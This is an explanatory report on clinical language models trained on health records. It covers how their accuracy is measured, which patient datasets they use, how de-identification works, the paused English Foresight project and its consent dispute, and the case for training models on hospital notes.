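# Language models trained on electronic health records and their safety in hospitals

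## What clinical language models are and how their accuracy is measured

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large number of examples to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. Since at least 2019, researchers have trained language models on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that hospitals and clinics keep on each patient, hoping to reduce clinicians' paperwork or give early warning of problems. Researchers disagree about whether such training is worthwhile and about what a hospital should know about a model before using it.

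### What a record holds

A doctor sending an invented patient home after five days in hospital might type, "71F w/ HFrEF, adm w/ SOB. AKI on adm, improved w/ diuresis. NAEON. Cont ASA. Lives alone. F/U cards 2 wks." This means that the patient, a 71-year-old woman, has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (her heart pumps out too little blood with each beat) and came in short of breath. Her kidneys were acutely injured on arrival and improved once drugs had cleared the excess fluid. She had no acute events overnight, continues on aspirin, and has a cardiology follow-up in two weeks. Her file also holds structured entries, which repeat some of this information in another form.

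| Fact | Free-text note | Coded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | "HFrEF, adm w/ SOB" | Diagnosis code I50.23 |
| Kidney injury | "AKI on adm, improved w/ diuresis" | Diagnosis code N17.9; creatinine 1.9 mg/dL on day 1, 1.2 on day 5 |
| Aspirin | "Cont ASA" | Drug code B01AC06, dose, frequency |
| Home situation | "Lives alone" | No entry |

About 80% of the health record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026). This text is hard to read, partly because it contains so much shorthand. Physicians in the focus groups of *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* gave SOB, HFrEF, AKI and NAEON as examples, and warned that colleagues interpret some abbreviations differently even within one specialty. *Structure, content, unsafe abbreviations,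 and completeness of discharge summaries* reports 750 unexplained abbreviations in 100 Austrian discharge summaries, one in five of which lacked the reason for admission.

Diagnosis codes are tidier than clinical notes, but they are not an independent account of the illness. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a Boston hospital where trained staff assign the codes after reading the signed notes. The codes are used for billing. A stay can have up to 39 of them, and the billing department has little reason to rank them by medical importance. Laboratory values come more directly from the patient because they are measured on a specimen.

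### How a model learns from it

A model receives its input as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. In prose, a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, while in a coded record it stands for a medical event or part of one. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model that takes coded records as input. It comes from Epic Systems, a US company that sells EHR software, and has a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens. The code for low-dose aspirin, B01AC06, is split into three tokens (B01, AC and 06) so that related drugs share tokens. For a creatinine result, the model receives only which of 30 ranges the value fell into. Other tokens mark the passage of time.

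Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict missing text in unlabelled records. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, hid 15% of the tokens in hospital notes and trained their model, NYUTron, to restore them. Other models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Pretraining requires no annotation, so developers can use millions of notes. They can also continue the pretraining of a general model on medical text, which is how many of the medical models in the review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* were made.

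Fine-tuning then trains the model for a specific task. For readmission, developers pair each old discharge note with a label recording whether the patient came back within 30 days, and adjust the model's internal weights until its outputs fit the labels. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their model Lang1 repeatedly during pretraining on hospital notes and web text. Its reading comprehension improved as training went on, but its ability to tell which patients would be readmitted, die or have a long stay remained close to chance until they fine-tuned it.

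A hospital without the staff or computers for fine-tuning can put a few solved cases, called in-context examples, into the prompt without changing the model's weights. At Imperial College Healthcare in London, Carenzo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the notes to summarise along with four examples, which the doctors had chosen from the best results of an earlier round.

Zero-shot use means giving the model no examples of the task. With a text model, the user asks a question, often in multiple-choice form. A model of coded events can't take a question, so it simulates possible continuations of the patient's record instead. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates 100 continuations, 60 of which contain a readmission, for an estimated risk of 60%. To predict 30-day readmission, Nagarathnam and colleagues generate 80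 continuations per discharge and discard any that end before day 30 without a readmission.

Models also differ in design. An encoder processes a whole passage at once, so it can use the words before and after each word to interpret it. It turns the passage into numbers, from which a small added layer computes a category or a probability. NYUTron is an encoder, and so is the University of Florida's GatorTron. A decoder produces one token at a time, from left to right, which is how the GPT models write prose and how Curiosity extends a timeline. An encoder-decoder, such as ClinicalT5, has one part that processes the note and another that writes the answer. NYUTron needs separate fine-tuning and a separate output layer for every task, while a single copy of Lang1, a decoder, can handle five tasks by picking among answer options. However, an encoder that returns only a probability cannot add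 a false sentence to a patient's chart.

### Four kinds of model

Design does not reveal what a model learned from, and much of the confusion in this field is about training data.

A **note-trained model** is a language model whose training text includes a large share of clinicians' notes. The training text can also include other sources. Lang1's developers, for example, had 80 billion tokens of hospital text and 627 billion tokens of web text, and drew equally on the two. An **event model** is trained on time-ordered sequences of coded events, which contain no prose. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes the first Epic models, which were trained on 115 billion such events, including diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results. A **biomedical model** is trained on journal articles or exam questions, and its training data may not include any patient records.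 A **general-purpose model**, such as GPT-4, is trained mainly on web text and was not built for medicine.

Researchers often call a language model "clinical" whether it was trained on clinical notes or on biomedical text. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 84 models published before March 2023 and classed 50 as clinical language models and 34 as models of whole patient histories, most of the latter built on codes. Only 23 of the 50 were trained mainly on clinical text, while 24 were trained mainly on biomedical publications. Developers had not tested roughly half of the 50 on clinical text at all, which is a serious gap because journal articles are edited and clinical notes are not. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) cites the radiology phrase "no evidence of evidence of fracture" as typical of the text a hospital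 model has to handle.

Some models fit more than one of these categories. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) took a general-purpose model, Mistral-7B, and trained it further on coded records written out in ordinary words. Replacing the words with bare code tokens made the model markedly worse at identifying which intensive-care patients would die. So the wording of an entry can carry useful information even when the underlying data are codes.

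### What hospitals want from them

The simplest use is extracting information, such as every drug named in a note or every sentence in a discharge summary that calls for an appointment or a repeat test. Summarising is harder because the model has to select and rephrase. A discharge summary draws on admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and test results, and one clinician often has to compile it without having witnessed most of the stay.

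A model may also estimate, at admission, the chance that a patient will die in hospital, so that staff can raise palliative care in time, or estimate at discharge the chance that the patient will return. Operational predictions help with running the hospital. For example, staff can use the expected length of stay to plan beds and staffing. Insurers denied claims in 12 to 14% of cases in the NYU data, and predicting a denial lets the hospital fill gaps in its documentation before it submits the claim. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital could misuse the same prediction to choose among patients.

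Each use needs its own measure of accuracy. Researchers score extraction against experts' annotations. For summaries, they may ask a doctor, as Carenzo and colleagues did, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" They evaluate predictions with statistics, which are easy to misread.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 120 of them return within 30 days, a rate close to the 11% at NYU Langone. A model gives each patient a risk score at discharge. The hospital picks a threshold and treats patients who score above it as high-risk.

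| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 384 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 496 | 520 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of readmitted patients whom the model flagged, here 96 of 120, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who were readmitted, here 96 of 480, or 20%. The model reached this recall by flagging nearly half of the hospital's patients.

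Overall accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is of little help here. This model's accuracy is 59%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 88%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when an outcome is uncommon.

Most papers therefore lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient who had the outcome a higher score than a random patient who did not; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. (Some papers write 0.79 as 79%, which does not mean that 79% of predictions were right.) AUROC uses the full ranking and no threshold, so the table above does not fix it, but it does allow an estimate. There are 120 × 880 = 105,600 pairs of one returning and one non-returning patient. Suppose the scores told the hospital nothing beyond flagged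 or not flagged, and count ties as half. Each of the 96 flagged returners then beats 496 patients and ties with 384, and each of the 24 missed returners ties with 496:

AUROC = [96 × (496 + 192) + 24 × 248] ÷ 105,600 = 0.68

Any useful ordering within the two groups raises the figure. If the scores of patients who return and those who don't form two bell curves of equal width, the same table implies an AUROC of about 0.76. This is close to real results. When Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron live on 29,286 discharges, it had an AUROC of 0.787, with 82.3% recall and 20.6% precision.

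A model can have a respectable AUROC and still raise many false alarms because AUROC compares one patient who returned with one who did not, while the hospital has more than seven patients who did not return for every one who did. The model correctly flags 80% of the patients who returned and wrongly flags 44% of those who did not, but the second group is so much larger that most of the flags are false alarms. Precision falls further when the outcome is rarer. If only 6% of patients returned and the model ranked them just as well, recall and AUROC would stay the same, but precision would drop to about 10%.

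Whether 384 false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alarm. That number may be acceptable if each one leads to a phone call, but it is almost certainly too many if each one keeps a patient in hospital for an extra night. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should come from this kind of medical reasoning and not from a statistical optimum. In their example of ovarian tumour surgery, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated that way. They also argue that no AUROC is high enough on its own to call a model useful.

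Such thresholds assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the outcome. A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the ranking or the AUROC, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 12% would match the observed rate but could not distinguish between them. Calibration especially needs checking in event models because, as Stanford HAI notes, the share of simulated futures containing a readmission need not equal the real-world risk.

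### Where opinions divide

Jiang and colleagues argue from their results with Lang1 that hospitals should train models on their own notes. Another view is that general-purpose models make this unnecessary. Its supporters can cite *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), where general models tended to beat medically specialised ones. A third view favours coded records pooled across many hospitals, as Nagarathnam and colleagues use, because they are a broader basis than any one hospital's notes. The last is that no model should guide care until someone has shown that it helps patients. Few could meet that standard at present. According to *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026), researchers have published hundreds of models for intensive care, but only a handful have reached the bedside and even fewer have reached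 a rigorous trial.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for in-house training weakens if record-trained models are no more accurate than general ones, or if their accuracy drops in live use, in other hospitals or for some groups of patients. That case also depends on whether a model can reveal the records it learned from. Anyone who wants a model to write in the chart needs to know how often it misstates the record. The case for demanding proof depends on what happened in the hospitals that have already used these models, and on who was checking.

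## The patient records used for training and who may permit their use

The collection of records used for training determines which patients, years and hospital writing habits a model learns from. Researchers have few collections to choose from, because hardly any are both large and open to outsiders.

| Collection | Source and period | Size | Contents | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One Boston hospital, 2001–2012 | More than 40,000 critical-care patients | Notes and structured entries | Researchers who take a course and sign an agreement |
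| MIMIC-IV | The same hospital, 2008–2019 | About 430,000 hospital stays | Structured entries, discharge summaries, radiology reports | As for MIMIC-III |
| UF Health | University of Florida hospitals and clinics, 2011–2021 | About 290 million notes, 82 billion words | Notes | The university and its partners |
| NYU Langone (NYUTron's training set) | New York hospitals, 2011–2020 | 7.25 million notes, 4.1 billion words | Notes | NYU's own researchers |
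| EHRSHOT | Stanford's hospitals and clinics | 6,739 patients, 41.6 million events | Structured entries | Researchers who sign an agreement |
| Epic Cosmos | 310 health systems, mostly in the United States | More than 300 million patients | Mainly structured entries | Health systems that contribute records |
| England's national data, as used for Foresight | Hospitals, GP practices and registries, November 2018 to December 2023 | About 57 million people, over 10 billion events | Structured entries | Approved researchers, inside NHS England's secure system |

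### Why so much research rests on one hospital

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its two main versions together hold about 1.2 billion words of notes. Lehman and Johnson (2023), in *Clinical-T5*, describe four models that they trained on this text. Two started from existing models, one trained on general text and the other on biomedical papers, and two started from random weights. Ten passes through the notes came to about 15 billion tokens. The notes are a small amount of text for training a language model, and the University of Florida's notes contain nearly seventy times as many words.

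MIMIC is popular partly because researchers anywhere in the world can use it without a partner at the hospital. They register, complete a standard course on research with patient data, sign a data use agreement and download the files. Most hospitals would gain little from sharing their records this way, and they would have to answer to patients if a name were left in. MIMIC probably also stays popular because a team that wants to compare its model with earlier ones has to test on the same records. Wornow and colleagues surveyed 84 models and found that most had been trained on small, narrow collections such as MIMIC-III.

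MIMIC-III covers only critical care patients at one American teaching hospital, and its newest notes date from 2012. It can't show how family doctors write or how chronic illnesses develop between admissions. MIMIC-IV adds ordinary wards and the emergency department, but its only notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. Training on these notes therefore leaves out the daily progress notes that doctors use to write discharge summaries.

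The larger Florida and NYU collections of notes are much more varied, but each comes from one regional organisation, and outsiders cannot inspect the text to see what a model might have learned from it. Stanford released EHRSHOT so that researchers could test event models on full patient histories, not only hospital stays. It contains no notes, and with fewer than 7,000 patients it is more useful for testing than for training.

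Epic Cosmos, the pooled database used to train Nagarathnam and colleagues' Curiosity model, is the largest source of training records. It covers only patients of hospitals that use Epic's software and have agreed to contribute, so it misses people treated elsewhere and people who rarely see a doctor. England's data come closest to covering a whole population, but the version used for Foresight had no clinicians' notes, blood test results or scans. Richard Dobson, one of the project's leaders, called these data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025).

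### How de-identification works

Before researchers see these records, someone normally removes or alters details that could identify a person. The usual American standard is a federal list of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, street addresses and exact dates.

A programmer starts with the structured entries, deleting the fields that directly identify someone and replacing the patient's number with a random code, called a pseudonym. Every entry for that patient has the same pseudonym, so that a blood test in March can still be matched to the same person's admission in April.

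MIMIC's curators shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, so a five-day stay still lasts five days but is recorded in a false year. They also group everyone over 89, because so few people are that old that an exact age could help identify them.

Free text is the hardest part of a record to de-identify. "Lives alone" doesn't identify the patient, but the same note might name the patient's daughter and the school where she teaches. Software has to find the text in each note that could identify someone and replace it with placeholders. Lehman and Johnson added these placeholders to ClinicalT5's vocabulary, so the model receives a single token in place of a first name.

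*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a tool that removes identifying details from clinical notes. It has Dutch and English versions that can run on a modest server without a graphics processor. Its developers scored the English version by the share of identifying characters it found, whether or not it labelled them correctly. This is sensible because a surname mislabelled as a town is still removed from the note. However, both English test sets were synthetic, and their text may be tidier than what doctors type.

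Even a small error rate can leave many identifying details in a large collection. If a hospital has a million notes with ten identifying details in each, and its software finds 99% of those details, 100,000 will remain. Hospitals therefore check samples by hand and usually restrict access as well.

Even after identifying details such as names are perfectly removed, the remaining medical history can be as distinctive as a name. The English campaign group medConfidential gives an example in its complaint to the data protection regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). According to the group, NHS England removes names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers but leaves every other field unchanged. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of her maternity care are almost certainly unique to her.

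Anyone who could search the data used for Foresight and knew the birthdays of a woman's three children would find her, and could then use her pseudonym to find every other diagnosis in her record. The data span about 1,900 days. Three births at least 300 days apart can fall on those days in some 350 million ways, far more than the number of women who could have had three children in England in that time, which is at most about a million.

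NHS England's director of data access, Michael Chapman, told reporters that it was "very hard with rich health data to give 100 per cent certainty" that nobody could be identified, according to ZME Science. NHS England relies instead on controlling who can search the data and what they can take away. Such controls can fail, and after leaks of data from half a million British research volunteers, Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that people are often vulnerable to re-identification.

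American and British law treat de-identified patient records differently. In the United States, records that meet the federal standard for de-identification fall outside the health privacy rules, and a hospital may share them without asking patients. In Britain, as medConfidential points out, the regulator's guidance still treats pseudonymised records as personal data. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, was therefore wrong to describe the Foresight records as "anonymised" when the project was announced.

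### Who gives permission

Patients seldom decide individually whether their records may be used for training. For MIMIC, the hospital's ethics board waived consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and the curators had removed identifying details. PhysioNet, the website that distributes the data, then decides whether to approve each user. Lehman and Johnson applied the same access restriction to the model ClinicalT5, because a language model can sometimes reproduce text from its training records.

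At NYU and the University of Florida, the institution that holds the records also trains the model, so its own review board decides whether the records may be used. Cosmos is closer to a cooperative. Health systems contribute their patients' records and can use those of the other participants, under rules set by a council of participants.

Family doctors in England, known as general practitioners or GPs, have unusual control over patient records. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records. This means the GPs who run the practice decide what to share and are legally accountable for it. A researcher who wants records from the whole country would in principle need thousands of practices to agree.

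The pandemic created a way around this. In 2020 NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, began to collect the coded history of nearly every GP patient in the country. GPs agreed to the collection only for work on Covid-19. NHS Digital became part of NHS England, the body that runs the health service, in 2023. Under NHS England's published rules, a project that asks for GP data also goes to a Profession Advisory Group, which includes both of the main GP organisations: the British Medical Association (BMA), which is the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP).

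### The Foresight project

Foresight began as a much smaller model, described in *Foresight* (2022). Researchers at King's College London and University College London trained it mainly on records from two London hospital trusts, one general and one psychiatric. The general hospital supplied all its free text from 1999 to January 2021. A separate program picked out the medical concepts in the text, and the model learned to predict which concept would come next.

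For the national version, the researchers could start from codes. *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes an event model with a vocabulary of about 40,000 diagnoses, operations, drugs and other events. The researchers hoped to use it to forecast demand for services, identify patients at high risk and imitate clinical trials. They trained it in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system from which researchers can take results only after NHS staff have checked them. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records or the model.

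Published figures for the project's size differ. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and over 10 billion events, whereas Ellershaw and colleagues give 51 million people and 13 billion events.

The researchers accessed the data through an existing agreement. In 2020 NHS Digital had allowed a consortium to study Covid-19 and heart disease using linked national records. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), coordinated the consortium. The centre's own board approved individual projects under the agreement, and members of the public helped to review them. Foresight was one of these projects, and according to medConfidential it started in 2023.

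King's College London announced the work on 7 May 2025. Within a month the joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP had objected. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs "were not aware" that data collected for Covid-19 research were training an AI model, as reported in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. In early June NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer conducted a review.

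In its defence, NHS England said the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). medConfidential replied that the group's public minutes do not mention the AI model. Both statements can be true, because minutes that medConfidential quotes show the group discussing the consortium's overall application in June 2020 and July 2021, more than a year before Foresight started. The GPs' representatives had therefore seen the agreement, but nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone asked them about training a model under it.

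Whether Foresight counted as Covid-19 research is harder to settle. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) listed the Covid-19 restriction among its main points on 8 May, so medConfidential's later claim that the researchers and the press barely mentioned it until the objection is at least partly wrong. But the researchers' aims went well beyond the virus. Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the project, told The Independent that they were also testing whether the model could predict death or hospitalisation within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. This could be defended as research on the pandemic's indirect effects, such as heart attacks that followed missed appointments, but if those effects include 1,000 conditions, the restriction excludes very little.

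NHS England made a second decision in June 2025 that affected many more researchers. It ended the arrangement under which HDR UK's centre approved its own projects, and sent the pending ones to its independent Advisory Group for Data. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, the group at first declined to support most of them. It later accepted eight revised projects but asked NHS England to check any amendments carefully. The initial refusals suggest that the internal reviews had been less strict than the normal process, although a failed first application does not show that a project was improper.

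### Where the case stands

Foresight is still on hold. NHS England's page describes it as "currently paused". medConfidential reported the same status after August 2026 in *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long and hostile article about people involved in the project.

The ICO's conclusions about Foresight are known only second-hand. Its disclosure log *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 it released some of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and withheld the rest, but the log gives no finding. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the ICO investigated a complaint from the BMA and concluded that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which removed the basis for the complaint against HDR UK. The article also says that the ICO accepted the description of Foresight as a Covid-19 project and, elsewhere,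 that the ICO found a failure to follow NHS England's rules. Both could be true, but the article says the ICO's report "seems not to be public", and without it outsiders cannot tell what the ICO decided about the use of GP data.

medConfidential disputes the ruling on HDR UK. It points out that the project's own preprint, which the researchers published in August 2026, tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK's centre first. This is weak evidence, because an organisation can handle enquiries without making the decisions. The centre's written procedures are more telling. They state that its board "decides whether each project is approved", which sounds much more like the role of a controller.

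The preprint is also the best evidence on whether the model worked. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers report that they trained several versions, including one on the full training set, before they lost access. They used the model to predict direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19 for patients in a separate test set and calculated overall performance measures. But they had not yet asked NHS England to check these measures for release, so they stayed inside the secure system.

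medConfidential concludes that the preprint "confirms it has no evidence of success". As a description of the public record, this is fair. Nobody outside the project can compare Foresight's accuracy with that of another model or even of a simple formula based on age and past illness. NHS England's case study nevertheless states that the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which no published result supports. (King's College London was more careful and wrote mostly about what the model "could" do.) The claim would be misleading if readers took it to mean that the researchers had run no tests or that the model had failed them. The tests exist, and their results are unknown.

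Releasing a table of summary statistics would carry far less privacy risk than releasing the model, and it would answer part of the criticism. According to medConfidential, the researchers never submitted the project to the Advisory Group for Data, a step that might have made such a release possible.

### Population data and permission

The researchers argue for using everyone's records partly on grounds of fairness. A single hospital may see only three patients with a particular disease, too few for a model to learn much about it. Local data also include few people from small ethnic minorities. Tomlinson argued that a model meant to benefit all patients "needs to have seen that during training", which is possible with national data but not with data from two London trusts. Records from volunteers alone would probably be less representative, because people who volunteer for research tend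 to be healthier and better off.

They can also point out that the records never left the secure system, that the companies involved could not see them, and that patients had helped to review the project. One of those patients, quoted by King's College London, hoped that the research would help to identify linked conditions and reduce the risk of new ones. Delay also harms patients if a working model would have led to earlier treatment, but nobody has published the results needed to judge how much.

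The doctors objected to the scope of the data's use; they did not argue that the model was useless or that anyone had leaked data. In a statement from the RCGP (2025), its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that patients need to trust that nobody will use their data "beyond what they've given permission for", and that without this trust any benefits of AI would suffer. Patients tell a GP about addiction, abuse or suicidal thoughts because they understand that the information is for their care. If they come to expect other uses, some may say less, which would harm both their treatment and the data.

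medConfidential takes a similar position on permission and accepts more of the researchers' case than its tone suggests. Its complaint states that the project "could have been done safely" under the agreed procedures. It wants to let people who object keep their records out, and that was only partly possible with Foresight. According to ZME Science, patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records were excluded, but their hospital visits, vaccinations and registry entries were not. Nor can the researchers simply delete one person's influence from a model once they have trained it.

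Some evidence suggests that mistrust leads patients to withdraw their data. About 60,000 more patients opted out of sharing NHS data over four months in 2026, and the health innovation minister, James Frith, blamed mistrust of the American software company Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). These withdrawals were unrelated to Foresight, and they amount to roughly one person in a thousand, too few to spoil a national dataset. The effect would be more serious if they continued for years, or if the patients who left came mainly from the groups that national data are supposed to represent better.

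The two sides disagree more about whether permission to use records for one purpose extends to another than about the technology. The government has since moved towards the researchers' position. According to medConfidential, a new legal direction in 2026 allows the pandemic GP records to be reused for other purposes. Ali describes a further proposal that would shift control of patient records from clinicians to politicians. These changes would make a project like Foresight easier to authorise, but would not require GPs' patients to be told about it or give those patients a fuller way to refuse.

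## The case for training language models on hospital notes

A hospital that trains a model on its own notes already holds the records, so it avoids one of the difficulties that halted Foresight. Three groups have made the fullest case for training on hospital notes. Eric Lehman and colleagues trained models on MIMIC for *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* A University of Florida team trained GatorTron mostly on that university's notes. At NYU Langone, Lavender Jiang, Eric Oermann and colleagues built NYUTron and then Lang1. All three groups think notes are too unlike public text for a general-purpose model to handle well, but they disagree about how large a model needs to be.

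### What notes offer

Clinical notes are unedited and full of shorthand, and they often omit subjects and verbs. Hospitals also keep them confidential, so a general-purpose model may have learned from thousands of articles about heart failure but from very few lines like "71F w/ HFrEF, adm w/ SOB."

Lehman and colleagues argue that medical knowledge doesn't make up for a lack of training on hospital notes. GatorTron, which was trained mostly on such notes, scored ten points lower on US medical licensing exam questions than PubMedGPT, which was trained on biomedical papers, but it did better on most of their measures of interpreting notes.

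The NYU group is more concerned with getting hospitals to use predictions. LACE, a standard readmission score, uses the length of stay, whether the admission was an emergency, a measure of chronic illness and the number of recent emergency visits. Programmers have to find each of these in the record and clean the data. Jiang and colleagues partly blame this work for the "last-mile problem", in which researchers publish predictive models that hospitals never use. A doctor's note already brings the important facts together, so a model that takes the note as input needs only one connection to the record.

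Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large language model for electronic health records*, add that clinicians resist filling in more structured fields because it increases their paperwork. Much of the detail about a patient is therefore only in prose. But the model then depends on what the doctor chose to write, and when. If a doctor signs the discharge note an hour before the patient leaves, staff have little time to act on a high score.

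### How a model learns by filling gaps

ClinicalBERT, GatorTron and NYUTron learned by restoring hidden tokens, a method called masked-word prediction. Both ClinicalT5 models used a variant called span corruption, which hides runs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows each method applied to part of the invented note from earlier, with more than the usual 15% of tokens hidden to keep the example short.

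| Method | Text given to the model | Text it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-word prediction | 71F w/ BLANK, adm w/ SOB. AKI on adm, improved w/ BLANK. | HFrEF; diuresis |
| Span corruption | 71F GAP-A, adm w/ SOB. AKI on adm, GAP-B. | GAP-A w/ HFrEF GAP-B improved w/ diuresis |

The only clues to the missing diagnosis are in the words around it. Many illnesses cause shortness of breath, but a kidney injury that improves once the patient loses fluid fits heart failure much better than asthma. A model trained on many similar notes will give heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (HFrEF) a higher probability than asthma.

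For each hidden token, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty, called the loss.

Span corruption comes from T5, an encoder-decoder that Google researchers introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). It replaces each run of removed tokens with one marker, so the model has to work out how many tokens are missing as well as what they are. In the paper's example, 25 markers replace 75 tokens in a 500-token passage, an average of three tokens each. The input shrinks to 450 tokens and the model produces about 100, so training is faster than if it wrote out the whole passage. Because T5 produces text, developers can later fine-tune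 it to write a summary or a label without adding a new output layer.

### From ClinicalBERT to two models called ClinicalT5

| Model | Year | Starting point | Clinical training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 2019 | BioBERT | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes | 110 million |
| GatorTron | 2022 | Random weights | 82 billion words from Florida, plus MIMIC-III | 345 million to 8.9 billion |
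| ClinicalT5 (University of Oregon) | 2022 | SciFive | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes | 220 or 770 million |
| Clinical-T5 (Lehman's team) | 2023 | Random weights or an existing model | 1.2 billion words from MIMIC-III and IV | 220 or 770 million |
| NYUTron | 2023 | Random weights | 4.1 billion words from NYU | 109 million |
| Lang1 | 2025 | Random weights | 60 billion words from NYU | 100 million to 7 billion |

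Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

*Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model now usually called ClinicalBERT, though another team gave the same name to a different model trained on MIMIC-III that year. Alsentzer and colleagues built their best-known version from BioBERT, which other researchers had made by training Google's BERT encoder further on biomedical papers. They continued the training on MIMIC-III for 150,000 steps, each with 32 passages of up to 128 tokens, for a total of at most 614 million tokens, or roughly one pass through the notes. The whole procedure took 17 to 18 days on a single graphics processor. They released the model partly because they thought some laboratories lacked the resources to do even this much training.

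Training on hospital notes changed which words the model treated as similar. In BioBERT, the nearest neighbours of "discharge" were "admission", "wave" and "sight", and after training they were all hospital terms. But ClinicalBERT was no better than BioBERT at finding names and other identifying details. Alsentzer and colleagues suspect this is because MIMIC's curators had replaced those details with placeholders, so the model never learned how a name appears in a note.

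Yang and colleagues thought that clinical models had been too small. They trained GatorTron from random weights on more than 90 billion words, nine-tenths of them from the University of Florida's clinical notes and most of the rest from biomedical papers and Wikipedia. They trained it to fill in missing words and to judge whether two neighbouring sentences were in the right order. Training the largest version took about six days on 992 processors.

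The same university later built a decoder, GatorTronGPT, with up to 20 billion parameters. According to *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, its developers trained it on the 82 billion clinical words and 195 billion words of general English. They also used it to generate 20 billion words of synthetic clinical text and trained another encoder on that text. The original GatorTron is still in use, and *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* (2026) tested it alongside Meta's Llama 3.1.

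Lu, Dou and Nguyen (2022) built ClinicalT5 because they wanted a clinical model that could generate text, which ClinicalBERT and GatorTron could not do. They started from SciFive, a T5 model already trained further on biomedical papers, and trained it for another 10,000 steps on MIMIC-III. Their settings imply that this covered about 41 million tokens, or 123 million if each of their three processors handled a separate batch. Even the higher figure is only about 15% of the text in MIMIC-III, so the modest gains they report over SciFive are weak evidence of what longer training on notes could achieve.

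Lehman's team used at least 300 times as many tokens for its largest training runs. In the team's paper, "Clinical-T5-Base" is a model trained from random weights. But on Lehman and Johnson's download page, that name refers to a model that started from Google's T5, and the one trained from random weights is "Clinical-T5-Scratch".

### Starting from scratch or from an existing model

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn English and clinical shorthand at the same time. Continued pretraining instead starts with the weights of a model already trained on other text. This usually takes less computation, and one processor was enough for ClinicalBERT.

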